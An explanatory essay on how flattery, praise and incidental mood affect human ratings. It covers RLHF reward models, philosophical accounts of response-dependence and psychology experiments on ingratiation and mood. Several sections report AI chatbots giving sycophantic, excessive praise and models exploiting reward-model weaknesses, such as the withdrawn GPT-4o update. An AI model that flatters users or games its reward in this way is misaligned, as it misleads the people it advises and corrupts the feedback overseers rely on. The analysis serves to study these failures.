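# Flattery, Mood and Feeling in Human Ratings: When a Pleased Rater's Approval Reflects Value

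## Ratings, feelings and what approval can show

A rating is a person's recorded judgment of something, such as a mark on an essay, a star score for a taxi ride, a manager's yearly appraisal or a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer. People use ratings to decide what to buy and whom to promote, and in the 2020s technology companies began to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems on them at a very large scale. Raters also have feelings when they give a rating. Some of the feeling was there beforehand, and some may come from the thing being rated, which can charm, console or praise the rater. Psychologists have studied these influences for decades as flattery, mood and liking. Philosophers have argued for much longer about the related question of whether our pleasure in a thing is evidence that it is good or part of what makes it good.

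A *rater* is anyone who scores or compares responses, whether a paid annotator, an ordinary user or a supervisor. A *response* is what they rate, usually an answer from a person or an AI system, and *approval* is a favourable rating, choice or thumbs-up. A record of approval doesn't show whether the rater liked an answer for its accuracy or for the compliment in its first line.

### How ratings train a model

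The large language models behind chatbots first learn to predict text from an enormous body of human writing. Developers then usually train them further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes this process in four steps. First, raters rank several outputs by some criterion, such as helpfulness. If more than one person ranked the same output, the designers then combine the rankings, for instance by majority. They use the results to build a *reward model*, a second model that scores any possible output. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often.

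The rater's task is small and repetitive. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a rater reads two candidate answers to the same prompt and marks a preference, often on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used eight points, which rules out a tie. Developers commonly reduce the mark to a choice of one answer over the other before training, which discards much of this detail. Users of finished products give an even cruder signal, a thumbs up or down on a single answer. Lambert also warns that the "chosen" answer was only preferred to the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

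*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses a real pair of replies as its running example. Someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model replies only "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The rater preferred the longer reply. We can't tell from the record whether the rater knew the right name, liked the modest tone, or took length as a sign of care.

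The reward model turns thousands of such choices into scores. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead raises that to about 88%. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer would change nothing, as Liu and colleagues point out. A cheerful mood that raised a rater's opinion of both answers equally would therefore leave the comparison unchanged, though it could well turn a thumbs-down on a single answer into a thumbs-up. A compliment in only one of the two answers does not cancel out. If raters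 favour it even slightly, the reward model that best predicts their choices will give points for compliments.

The last step of training then pushes the language model towards whatever scores well. Developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Liu and colleagues explain that without it, the language model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model without really improving. The penalty is not always enough. The best-known case is the overly flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

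### Why anyone uses approval at all

Given these hazards, checking answers against a key would be simpler, and developers do so where a key exists. In mathematics and programming, a program can often mark an answer right or wrong. *StoryAlign* (2026), a study of reward models for fiction, notes that writing has no such standard solutions. Lambert illustrates the contrast with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which he asked Claude and ChatGPT to write in February 2025. Anyone can look up who the president of the United States is, but not which poem is better. People can still compare the poems, which they find much easier than writing a good one. The same is true of politeness or tone, where no single reply is correct.

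An alternative is to write down what makes a poem or a joke good and have a machine apply the list. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They gathered 317 million verdicts on 2.8 million texts in seven fields. People had given these verdicts, such as upvotes, prizes and editors' acceptances, for their own purposes. The researchers then predicted the verdicts in three ways: with checks that a computer program can run, with those checks plus criteria written in words, and with a model that also learned directly from the texts and verdicts. Criteria that someone could put into words accounted for at least 85% of shared preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61 to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review.

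So written criteria leave something out, possibly a lot, but it is less clear that everything they leave out is merit. Spangher and colleagues removed influences that plainly have nothing to do with quality, such as the hour someone posted a text, and they do not claim that what was left is expert knowledge. Most readers could still share a taste because charm sways them.

Developers can train a model without human judgments and still use them to evaluate the result. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes a method that improves a model's creative writing without human preference data. Yet one of its two headline results for creative writing is that people preferred the new model's work to the old model's 70.5% of the time. Creative writing has no answer key, so it is hard to see what other evidence would have been convincing.

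### Feelings from the response and feelings from elsewhere

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) call a preference label "a situated record of comparative judgment". They suspect that a rater's stress or fatigue affects the label, and they write an answer's score as depending on both the answer and the rater's state. Their paper offers only a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. Psychologists make a more basic distinction between feelings caused by the thing being judged and feelings caused by something else.

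Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016), in *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, use one scene to illustrate two kinds of feeling. You are walking through a park on a warm day, eating your favourite ice cream, when someone from a charity shows you a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl who faces starvation, and asks for a donation. Your reaction to the photograph is an *integral* feeling, because it is caused by the thing you are judging. Your good mood from the sun and the ice cream is an *incidental* feeling, because it is present while you decide but has another cause. A *mood* is a mild, lasting feeling with no particular object, whereas an emotion such as anger is stronger and is about something. If you mistake your good mood for warmth towards the charity, you have made an error that psychologists call *misattribution*.

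A rater who discounts incidental feelings and trusts integral ones can still be misled. Västfjäll and colleagues call integral feeling a "genuine" reaction to its target, but that describes only the feeling's cause. Lerner, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Emotion and Decision Making*, give the example of a person who drives because they are afraid to fly. The fear is a reaction to flying itself, but it is a poor guide to the danger, because driving the same distance is much more likely to be fatal.

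Raters who feel nothing would not help either. The same review describes patients with injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain that brings emotion and thought together. In gambling experiments, they kept picking the riskier option, even to the point of bankruptcy, although they fully understood that it was worse. The reviewers think the patients lacked the twinge of fear that steers other people away.

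Like the fear of flying, the pleasure a rater takes in flattery is integral, meaning that it comes from the thing being judged. The compliment is part of the response, but the pleasure it gives carries little information about whether the rest of the response is right. Knowing the cause of a feeling is therefore not enough to decide whether it should count. One also has to know what the rating is meant to establish.

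### Approval as evidence and approval as part of the quality

Suppose someone asks whether they may deduct the cost of a home office on their income tax return. The tax code and the person's circumstances determine the correct answer. An accountant's approval of a reply is evidence, possibly very good evidence, that the reply is correct, but it does not make the reply correct. A wrong answer would still be wrong even if every accountant in the country approved of it because it came with a charming letter.

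A joke seems different. It is hard to make sense of a joke that is very funny although nobody, of any background and in any frame of mind, could ever be amused by it. Here the reaction appears to be part of what the quality is. Philosophers call such qualities *response-dependent*, and a simple schema captures the idea:

x is good if and only if suitable people would react with R to x in conditions K.

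For a joke, "funny" replaces "good" in the schema and amusement replaces R. The schema also fits colours. On one theory in the encyclopedia article *Response-Dependence Theories*, red things are those that look red in suitable conditions. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) notes that a full account of this sort has to specify which beings react and in which conditions. For colours that is fairly easy, since the account can specify people with ordinary eyesight in daylight. Even for colours, then, some reactions do not count, such as seeing a white wall as red under a red lamp.

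With jokes, and with most of what people rate, the dispute is over what goes into K, such as whether the audience must be sober, whether they may be in love with the comedian, and whether it counts if the joke flatters them. In *Response-Dependent Responsibility*, Shoemaker (2017) doubts that anyone can list the standard conditions for amusement. He has two other objections to defining the funny as whatever typically amuses people. First, when we explain why a joke is funny, we point to the joke and hardly ever to how much people laugh. Second, we sometimes say that a popular comedian is not funny, which would make no sense if popularity settled the matter.

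One response is to look for a property that makes jokes funny whether or not anyone laughs. Amusement would then be evidence, as it is for the accountant. The best-known candidate is incongruity, a clash between what we expect and what we get. Shoemaker offers counterexamples, such as a Dalí painting, which is incongruous but mostly leaves people baffled. He instead defines the funny as whatever *merits* amusement. A roomful of people can then laugh at something that isn't funny, but being funny is still nothing more than meriting amusement.

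Moving from K to merit does not remove the difficulty for someone collecting ratings, who still has to decide which laughs to count. Accounts of an ideal judge, in the tradition of David Hume, try to settle this. The word "would" in the schema also matters, because even if being funny consists in how suitable people would react in the right conditions, an actual rater may be unsuitable or in the wrong conditions. A single thumbs-up is then only evidence of how such people would react. The joke and the tax answer differ in the quality behind the thumbs-up.

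Coyne draws a related distinction among the jobs that AI developers give their raters. Raters may *extend* the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers can then overrule them freely. They may supply *evidence*, either about a fact or about what the wider community prefers. Or they may have *authority*, like a small legislature, so that their verdict gives developers a reason to act because of who the raters are. Authority is the closest of these to the case of the joke, but it differs because a representative panel may have the right to decide how a chatbot talks about religion even though its decision doesn't make that way of talking good.

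Developers rarely tell raters which of these jobs they have. Coyne gives the example of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which instructed the raters of an early model to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A conscientious rater could take this as a question about company policy, their own convictions, or what most people would think. A rater who enjoyed an answer also cannot tell from the instruction whether that enjoyment is part of what the company wants to know.

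### How much an approval is worth

The value of approval as evidence depends on how much more often good answers get it than bad ones. In a hypothetical set of 100 good answers and 100 bad ones, a rater approves of 80% of the good answers and 30% of the bad ones. That makes 110 approved answers, of which 80 are good, so approval raises the chance that an answer is good from 50% to about 73%.

Now suppose that every answer opens with some well-judged praise for the rater, and that this raises the two probabilities to 0.9 and 0.6. The rater approves of 90 good answers and 60 bad ones. Approvals have risen from 110 to 150 out of 200, so anyone watching the approval rate would think the answers had improved, though only the praise has changed. Thirty of the forty extra approvals went to bad answers, and an approved answer now has only a 60% chance of being good.

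The praise makes approval less informative because it lowers the ratio between the two probabilities, from about 2.7 to 1.5. Had it raised both in proportion, to 0.96 and 0.36, an approval would have been as informative as before. In an example like this one, praise usually raises approval of bad answers more because good answers already get most of the approval they can. Disapproval becomes slightly more informative, since a rater who rejects an answer despite its compliments probably has a reason. Before the praise, 20 of the 90 rejected answers were good (22%); afterwards, 10 of 50 were (20%).

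### Three replies to one question

The tax answer and the joke are clear cases, but much of what people ask of friends, managers and chatbots is less clear. For example, a worker might learn in the afternoon that a promotion has gone to a colleague, and ask that evening whether to resign before the night is over. There are three possible replies.

Reply A is warm. It acknowledges how much it must hurt to be overlooked after years at a firm, and tells the worker that resigning tonight is the right thing to do. Reply B is as warm as A and acknowledges the same hurt, but it is candid about the risks: the worker has no other job yet, the rent will still be due, and they can send the letter next week as easily as tonight. Reply C is equally candid about the same risks but has no warmth.

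The replies separate two things that usually come together: *acknowledgement*, which recognises what a person feels, and *endorsement*, which tells them that their belief or plan is right. A and B both acknowledge the worker's feelings, but only A endorses the plan. C is as candid as B but less warm. If the worker prefers A to C, we cannot tell whether the warmth or the endorsement made the difference. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* for AI models that serve people's long-term well-being, think that ratings blur this distinction. When raters reward affirmation, models come to treat emotional support and agreement as the same thing. In their view, approval works well where a person can judge success immediately, as with clear instructions or working code, and much less well for relationships and hard decisions, where the pleasing answer and the useful one often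 differ. The worker will rate the reply tonight but will not know for months whether resigning was wise.

It also matters who gives the rating. The firm, not the replies, caused the worker's anger, but that anger is what the question is about. A paid annotator who reads the same exchange the next morning has no such anger and no rent at stake. Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who wrote a prompt should also rate the answers, because a separate rater might reward less sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise where the case calls for correction or doubt. But a separate rater would also be a poor judge of whether B's first sentences comforted the worker.

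## Flattery and why its targets rate the flatterer higher

In Plato's *Gorgias*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, Socrates complains that flattery "aims at the pleasant and ignores the best". He is mainly attacking public speaking, but he uses food to explain. He calls cookery "flattery disguised as medicine" because a cook knows which foods people enjoy and passes this off as a doctor's knowledge of which foods are good for the body. He says that if a doctor and a cook competed before a jury of boys, or of men as foolish as boys, over which of them understands healthy food, the doctor would starve to death.

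The boys are honest raters who enjoy the cook's dishes and say so. Their verdict goes wrong because the question was about health, which has little to do with what they enjoy. Later in the dialogue, Socrates and his opponent Callicles agree that telling good pleasures from bad ones takes professional skill. The boys' sincerity doesn't make up for their lack of that skill.

### What counts as flattery

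Plato uses the term much more broadly than we do, counting even baking and cosmetics as flattery. In ordinary use, *flattery* is praise meant to please its target, whether or not the target deserves it. Eylon and Heyd (2008), in *Flattery*, still find two elements of the modern idea in Plato: the flatterer tries to please and disregards the truth.

Psychologists treat flattery as one form of *ingratiation*, which is anything people do to be liked. Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* lists other forms, such as doing favours, showing loyalty, smiling, asking interested questions and mentioning things in common. Whether an act counts depends on its motive. Helping a friend study for an exam is ingratiation if you do it because you want to borrow their car, but not if you only want to help. Edward Jones, whose 1964 book shaped research on the subject, observed that the aim is usually practical,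 such as a pay rise, a loan or a good grade. Vonk thinks people often ingratiate themselves without noticing, so the motive need not be a conscious plan.

Agreeing with someone is another way to be liked, and it is easy to confuse with praise. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a communication research paper, groups flattery and other ingratiation under the word "sycophancy". *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) separates praise from agreement, which helps with measurement. Praise evaluates a person or their work, whereas agreement adopts their position. A chatbot can call an argument brilliant and then reject its conclusion, or accept the conclusion without a compliment. "I understand why you feel that way" acknowledges a feeling without praising or agreeing.

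Eylon and Heyd also separate flattery from politeness, tact and bribery. Politeness follows conventions that everybody knows, so nobody takes a polite formula as a serious claim about their merits. Tact means leaving things unsaid to spare someone embarrassment, whereas a flatterer says things better left unsaid. Bribery is the most similar to flattery, but a gold coin keeps its value after the bribe, while a compliment is worthless as a compliment once we learn why the speaker gave it.

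An intern who wants a job tells the head of a firm that her speech was the best of the conference. The intern would have said this about any speech, but it happens to be true. Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023), in *Too Naïve to Lead*, would call this flattery, because they define flattery as praise, "whether accurate or not", that aims at being liked for personal gain. Eylon and Heyd agree, and they add that a flatterer's compliment "does not transmit knowledge" even when it is true, since the flatterer would have said something false just as readily. The intern's praise is as likely after a bad speech as after a good one, so it should not change the head's opinion of hers.

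That conclusion seems slightly too strong, because a flatterer who wants to sound convincing has a reason to pick out real merits. If the intern praises the story at the end of the speech, the head may learn something about the story, but still nothing about whether the whole speech was good.

A grandfather who tells his grandson that a dull poem is a masterpiece isn't flattering him if he believes it and wants nothing in return. Yet the boy ends up with the same false opinion of the poem that a flatterer would have given him, and probably the same inflated opinion of the person who praised it. Motive is a good guide to how much we should blame the speaker, but whether the poem deserved the praise matters more for interpreting the boy's rating of his grandfather. The same is true of chatbots, and it is doubtful that they have motives at all.

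### How far ingratiation moves a judgment

Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, pooled the experiments and field research available at the time. Ingratiation had a small positive effect on evaluations of performance and a significantly stronger one on liking. Cavazza and Guidetti, in *Captatio Benevolentiae*, conclude from Gordon's results on praise that it makes people like the person giving it and, to a much lesser extent, think that person competent.

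So a manager flattered by an employee is more likely to conclude "I like working with her" than "her reports are excellent". This is mildly reassuring for anyone who can ask the manager about the employee and her work separately, but a thumbs-up doesn't show which of the two the manager is approving.

Small effects also matter more in close comparisons. If two answers are equally good and a compliment adds 0.2 points to one of them, then under the Bradley–Terry formula raters prefer that answer about 55% of the time, since σ(0.2) ≈ 0.55. That difference is large enough for a reward model to learn from.

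Gordon's averages also combine very different situations. The effect varied with the tactic, its transparency, the setting, the judge's gender, whether the judge was the target or an observer, and whether the ingratiator was addressing a superior, a subordinate or an equal. (Eylon and Heyd use the word "flattery" more narrowly than psychologists do, and think that bosses cannot normally flatter their staff at all.) A small average could therefore include both skilful flattery that works very well and clumsy flattery that backfires. Cavazza and Guidetti cite earlier studies of shops in which compliments lost their effect, or backfired, once customers suspected an ulterior motive.

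### Why targets and onlookers disagree

When a salesperson tells a customer that she has excellent taste, the customer usually thinks better of the salesperson afterwards, while another shopper who overhears suspects a sales technique. Vonk's 2002 paper "Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery" attributes this difference to self-interest. The customer would like the compliment to be true, whereas the other shopper gains nothing from believing it. Doubting the salesperson would mean doubting the compliment, so the customer assumes the salesperson is sincere.

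Rogers and colleagues collect further explanations from earlier research. One is that most people already think well of themselves, so a compliment sounds accurate to them and gives them no reason to ask why anyone made it. Another is that people feel they owe something in return for kind words. These explanations differ in how badly they reflect on the target. If the customer has excellent taste and knows it, her trust is reasonable and the onlooker is too cynical. But a sense of debt could raise her rating of the flatterer even if she didn't believe the compliment.

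Flatterers and their targets often don't look closely at the exchange between them. Vonk reports Jones's idea that the two are in a kind of conspiracy, in which the flatterer wants something, the target enjoys the praise, and neither has much reason to examine the exchange because both come away content. Onlookers notice more, especially when a subordinate praises a superior, because the subordinate's dependence suggests a motive.

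Observers also draw conclusions about the person who falls for flattery. Rogers and colleagues examined how people see a leader who grants favours to flatterers, in seven main and six supplementary studies with 4,612 participants in total. Observers tended to regard such a leader as naive and less competent, and they thought the organisation less fair. In effect, they were discounting the leader's approval as evidence of merit.

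Flattery can also sway onlookers, so their ratings aren't necessarily accurate. Cavazza and Guidetti gave 63 Italian students a speech by an invented candidate for student representative. In one version, the candidate said he had always valued the students of their department. In another, he said the same to philosophy students, and in a third he paid no compliment. The students he had praised rated him highest, followed closely by those who read his praise of the philosophy students, then those who read no praise. Only the difference between the highest and lowest groups was statistically significant. In a second, larger experiment, a politician addressed either students or farmers, and his praise improved his ratings among onlookers as well as the audience he praised. Cavazza and Guidetti think that someone who speaks kindly of others comes across as kind.

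Onlookers can also judge a flatterer too harshly. In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta (2013) studied people who watched someone else receive a compliment that seemed sincere. The observers reacted negatively to the speaker at first, though not on reflection, and Chan and Sengupta attribute the initial reaction to envy. Using an outside rater instead of the target therefore removes the effect of being flattered but may introduce other influences, such as envy.

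### Compliments that the target sees through

The same two researchers, Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, had tested in 2010 whether flattery still works when its target recognises it. They used a leaflet in which a department store praised its readers' sense of fashion, although its writer had never seen them and the store plainly wanted their money. According to their university's account, HKUST (2010), some participants had five seconds to answer each question about the leaflet and the store, while others had unlimited time. The hurried participants gave much more favourable ratings, including of the store's sincerity.

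Chan and Sengupta explain this by proposing that the readers held two attitudes at once. The compliment produced an immediate favourable reaction, which they call the *implicit* attitude. With time to think, the readers noticed the motive and rated the store lower, and this considered judgment is the *explicit* attitude. The implicit attitude remained after the explicit one formed. The experiment with the five-second limit doesn't establish this by itself, because the hurried readers may not have had time to think about the motive.

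Their next experiment is harder to explain that way. Participants chose between a coupon from the flattering store and one from a store whose leaflet contained no compliments. Of those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, which is close to chance. Of those who came back three days later to choose, 80% took it, though they had had plenty of time to see through the leaflet. Over those three days, the reason for discounting the compliment seems to have faded faster than the pleasant impression. The size of the difference is uncertain because Medical Economics' *Flattery Will Get You Everywhere* (2010) mentions only 55 student participants.

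In a third experiment, participants learned unwelcome facts about the store, such as its high prices. Their considered opinion of it fell, but their implicit attitude did not. Flattery had less effect on people who wrote about one of their own good traits before they saw the leaflet. Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* adds that it had more effect on people who wrote about a trait they wanted to change. Both results fit the idea that compliments appeal to people's wish to think well of themselves, and so have less effect on those who have just satisfied that wish.

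These findings count against Eylon and Heyd's view that flattery succeeds only if its target takes it for an honest compliment. They allow for exceptions, and quote George Bernard Shaw's remark that what really flatters a man is "that you think him worth flattering". But a leaflet printed for everybody doesn't show that the store considers any particular reader worth flattering, so some of the pleasure seems to come from the words alone.

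Fogg and Nass (1997) found a similar result with computers. In *Silicon sycophants*, 41 people worked on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or neutral feedback. The flattery group knew that the computer's compliments had nothing to do with how well they had done. Compared with the group that got neutral feedback, they still felt better, reported that they had performed better, and had a higher opinion of the interaction and of the computer.

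People who received sincere praise responded much like those who received flattery. If praise had raised ratings by informing people that they had done well, flattery should have raised them less, because it contained no information about their performance. With about fourteen people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### Praise from chatbots

The computer in that experiment gave compliments on a fixed plan. A 2026 chatbot fits its praise to what the user has just said, so the user has more trouble telling whether the praise is automatic. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite research showing that people generally don't suspect AI systems of praising them for strategic reasons. If so, users lack the clue that usually puts onlookers on their guard, that the speaker has something to gain.

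To find out how much of this praise is excessive, one needs an estimate of how much would have been right. Vennemeyer and colleagues base theirs on two quantities between 0 and 1: the quality of what the user wrote, V, and the quality one would expect from that user, E. A right answer in school arithmetic deserves more praise from a five-year-old than from an engineer. Their formula is:

W = α · σ(β₀ + β₁(V − E)), and excess = max(0, P − W).

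Here W is the praise that the situation warrants, P is the praise in the response, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The constants α, β₀ and β₁ come from human judgments of which praise was excessive. With the made-up values α = 1, β₀ = −2 and β₁ = 4, and with both users answering correctly (V = 1), W is about 0.83 for the child if E is 0.1, and about 0.14 for the engineer if E is 0.95. A response with P = 0.8 is therefore within what the child's answer warrants but exceeds what the engineer's warrants by 0.66. The researchers make this comparison separately for praise of the person, of their effort and of the result, and combine the three with weights.

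People also judged the responses directly, and they found excessive praise in 49.6% of GPT-5.4's responses on moral reasoning, compared with 2.8% in school mathematics and 1.0% in chemistry. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they found it in 29.6% of responses on moral reasoning and 5.7% in chemistry. The formula gives 41.9% and 0.3% for the same model, so the individual percentages are less trustworthy than the contrast between fields. Newer models have since replaced both.

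Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised the "poetic, contemplative quality" of "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", a sentence the researchers used because it sounds deep and means very little. The models' praise was most often excessive when they called an ordinary contribution insightful, original or nuanced.

The contrast between fields may come partly from how V is measured. A chemistry answer is right or wrong, so V is 1 or 0. For moral reasoning, V is a score on a list of criteria, and a reader who disagrees with the criteria will also disagree about which praise is excessive. Two teachers, each with more than thirty years of teaching experience, judged responses without training in the method. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they agreed with each other at 0.58 and with the researchers at 0.45 on average. This is enough agreement to show that people outside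 the team recognise excessive praise, but it leaves a good deal of room for dispute.

The researchers also sorted interactions into ten groups by how much praise each one warranted. From the lowest group to the highest, average warranted praise for GPT-5.4 rose about two-hundredfold, from 0.04 to 8.12. The praise it gave rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. Better work did attract more praise, so a compliment from such a model is some evidence of quality, but much weaker evidence than the same words from a discriminating critic. When the researchers added "What do you think?" to the user's message and left the work unchanged, the share of GPT-5.4's responses with excessive praise rose from 7.1% to 15.2%.

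In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people in three studies read a conversation between a chatbot and a user and then describe the chatbot. The descriptions fell into three groups: *uncritical agreement* (supporting the user's view without questioning it), *obsequiousness* (excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and *excitement* (enthusiasm about the conversation).

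In the two studies that used the finished scale, readers who saw more excitement in a chatbot trusted it more (correlations of 0.24 and 0.25), while those who saw more obsequiousness trusted it less (−0.26 and −0.34). Uncritical agreement was almost unrelated to trust (−0.01 and 0.02). Ratings of the quality of the chatbot's information followed a similar pattern.

There are two reasons to be cautious about concluding that people welcome warm engagement and see through grovelling. One of the statements used to measure obsequiousness is that the chatbot "showed excessive flattery". Anyone who agrees with it has already decided that there was too much flattery, so some of the distrust may come from the wording. More importantly, the readers were judging compliments that a chatbot had paid to somebody else, and flattery usually looks worst to onlookers. The people who labelled excessive praise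 for Vennemeyer and colleagues were onlookers too.

Targets of flattery may well react differently from readers. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also examines how such chatbots affect the people they advise. Readers in the Social Sycophancy Scale studies distrusted obsequious chatbots, but this is weak evidence that users would rate a chatbot lower for flattering them.

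### Does flattery make a rating wrong?

A compliment can raise a rating without making it too high. Concluding that the rating is too high assumes that the rater would have given the correct rating without the compliment, which can be false in at least two ways. The rater may have been about to give too low a mark, in which case the compliment accidentally made the rating more accurate. Or the praise may have made the response better.

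Suppose a student asks for comments on a draft essay. One reader points out three mistakes. A second reader points out the same mistakes and adds that the fourth paragraph is the best, because it states the opposing view fairly before answering it. If that is true, the second reader's comments are more useful, because they also show the student what to keep and perhaps do more of, and the student is right to rate them higher. Praise can also help someone persevere, although Vennemeyer and colleagues cite research in which it undermined motivation.

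The reply works best for praise that comes with a reason. When Eylon and Heyd say that a flatterer's compliment transmits no knowledge, they have in mind someone who takes the flatterer's word for it. The student can instead check the reason given for praising the fourth paragraph. A bad motive is a reason to distrust a bare "excellent essay", but it doesn't affect whether the paragraph states the opposing view fairly.

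The purpose of the rating also matters, as it did with the tax answer and the joke. If a restaurant asks guests how pleasant their evening was, and the waiter's compliments made it more pleasant, the higher rating is accurate. But if the owner uses the same ratings to judge the cook, the compliments have misled the owner, even though no guest gave a false answer.

Even where praise can be useful, a rise in ratings doesn't show that the raters responded to its usefulness. To find out, researchers could give similar students comments in three versions: without praise, with accurate praise, and with equally warm but inaccurate praise. If the average ratings were 60, 72 and 70 out of 100, accurate praise would have raised the rating by 12 points and inaccurate praise by 10, so only 2 points could be credited to accuracy. The students who received accurate praise may have given the comments the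 rating those comments deserved, but they would have given nearly the same rating if the praise had been false.

In a small experiment by Fogg and Nass, participants rated a computer after a short task. They reacted similarly to its sincere praise and its flattery, which suggests that accuracy mattered little to them. But a student who has to revise an essay has more reason to care whether the praise is true.

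So the original argument fails and has to be replaced with a weaker one. If undeserved praise raises ratings about as much as deserved praise does, the increase is not evidence that responses containing praise are better, and anyone who uses the ratings to compare responses should try to remove it. This applies to ratings in aggregate and does not show whether any particular student's rating was wrong. Raters also should not mark down every response that contains a compliment, because then the reader who correctly identified the best paragraph would score below the one who mentioned only the mistakes.

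## Mood that has nothing to do with the thing rated

A compliment is part of the reply being rated, but a rater's mood can also come from things unrelated to the reply, such as sunny weather or a bad night. An influential psychological theory describes how such moods could affect judgments, as most of us assume they do, but its most famous evidence has not held up well. There is also very little direct evidence about the moods of people who rate AI systems.

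### How a mood gets into a judgment

According to the mood-as-information theory, described in Schwarz's *Feelings-as-Information Theory* (2010), people who have to evaluate something often ask themselves "How do I feel about this?" instead of considering its merits. They assume that any pleasant or unpleasant feeling they notice is about whatever they are attending to, and judge accordingly. For example, Tom feels good when he sees Susan, and so thinks well of her. If the weather caused the feeling, he probably won't notice his mistake, because people are more sensitive to what they feel than to its source.

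The error should disappear once Tom notices the real cause of his good feeling. If a friend remarks on the lovely weather, Tom has a reason to set the feeling aside and rely on whatever else he knows about Susan. Psychologists call this *discounting*. Conversely, if Tom feels good in a place that usually depresses him, he should give the feeling extra weight.

Tom can make this mistake without reasoning, because people rely on their feelings by default and have to think to set them aside. They therefore rely on their moods more when they are short of time, and less when they know the subject well and have other information to draw on. The weather should have fairly little effect on how an experienced tax accountant rates an answer about home offices, and more effect on someone who rates twenty unfamiliar poems before lunch.

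Mood could also affect a rating through memory. The psychologists Alice Isen and Gordon Bower developed this older account in the 1970s and early 1980s, proposing that a cheerful person more easily remembers cheerful things. A cheerful rater would then give a high score because more of the response's merits come to mind. Mentioning the weather should weaken the mood's influence if the rater was using the mood itself as evidence, but it should make little difference if the mood had brought real merits to mind, since the response would still have them.

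Finally, mood affects how carefully people think. In experiments that Schwarz reviews, researchers gave people strong or weak arguments for a view they opposed. Only the strong arguments persuaded sad people, while both kinds persuaded happy people moderately and about equally. Happy people also relied more on stereotypes and brand names. *How robust is the language architecture?* collects evidence that a good mood may also make eyewitnesses more susceptible to misleading information. This kind of influence makes it harder for raters to tell good responses from bad ones, rather than raising every score.

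Happy people can still think carefully, and they do when the task or the instructions require it. A paid rater told to check every claim may show little of this effect. On some tasks with right answers, online workers in pleasant moods have done better than other workers.

### A strange room and a telephone call

In the early 1980s, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore designed two experiments to separate the use of mood as evidence from mood's effect on memory. They describe them in *Mood as Information*, written twenty years later. Clore's basement laboratory had a small, dark, soundproofed room that a previous researcher had used for hearing experiments with monkeys. With insulation stapled to the walls and a single classroom chair, the room looked odd enough for people to believe almost anything about its effects.

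The students thought they were taking part in research on memory for sound. The experimenters told some of them that people had felt "depressed" and "kind of tense" in the room, and told others that it had made people feel elated. They told a control group nothing about side effects. While waiting to be tested on some piano notes, each student wrote in detail about a happy or sad event in their life, then answered questions about how satisfied they were with their life as a whole.

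This design favoured the memory account, because students who had just spent several minutes describing a sad event had sad memories fresh in mind, whatever they believed about the room. Yet their ratings still depended on that belief. Students who had described a sad event rated their lives lower, unless they thought the room was depressing them, in which case their ratings were about the same as those of people whose mood nobody had altered. Sad students who had expected the room to cheer them up gave particularly low ratings, as would happen if they took their sadness as strong evidence that their lives were going badly.

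In the other experiment, interviewers telephoned students and pretended to be calling from out of town. They called either on the first two sunny days of spring, after a long grey spell, or on rainy days once the grey weather had returned. In some calls they first asked, "By the way, how's the weather down there?" In others they said the research was about weather and mood. When nobody mentioned the weather, students' average life satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 6.57 on sunny days and 4.86 on rainy ones. When the interviewer had mentioned it, rain no longer lowered their answers.

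The original report, *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), lists 61 participants in the room experiment and 84 in the telephone experiment. It became one of the most cited papers in social psychology.

### Why only bad moods gave way

In both experiments, naming an outside cause removed the effect of bad moods but made no difference to people in good moods. Students who had written about a happy event still rated their lives highly even if they believed the room made people elated.

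Schwarz and Clore first thought this happened because most people feel mildly good most of the time. A bad mood is a departure from normal, so people look for a cause and readily accept one that somebody offers them. If so, the search should distract sad people and make them worse at other mental work. But when Schwarz and several colleagues tested this in 1990, the sad participants were the ones who examined arguments closely. He now thinks a bad mood makes people more analytic in general, including about their own feelings, because it signals that something is wrong. In his view, a good mood signals that all is well and nothing needs checking.

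If he is right, pleased raters are a particular problem, because a good mood would raise their ratings and also make them less inclined to ask where the mood came from. Mentioning the cause to them might not help.

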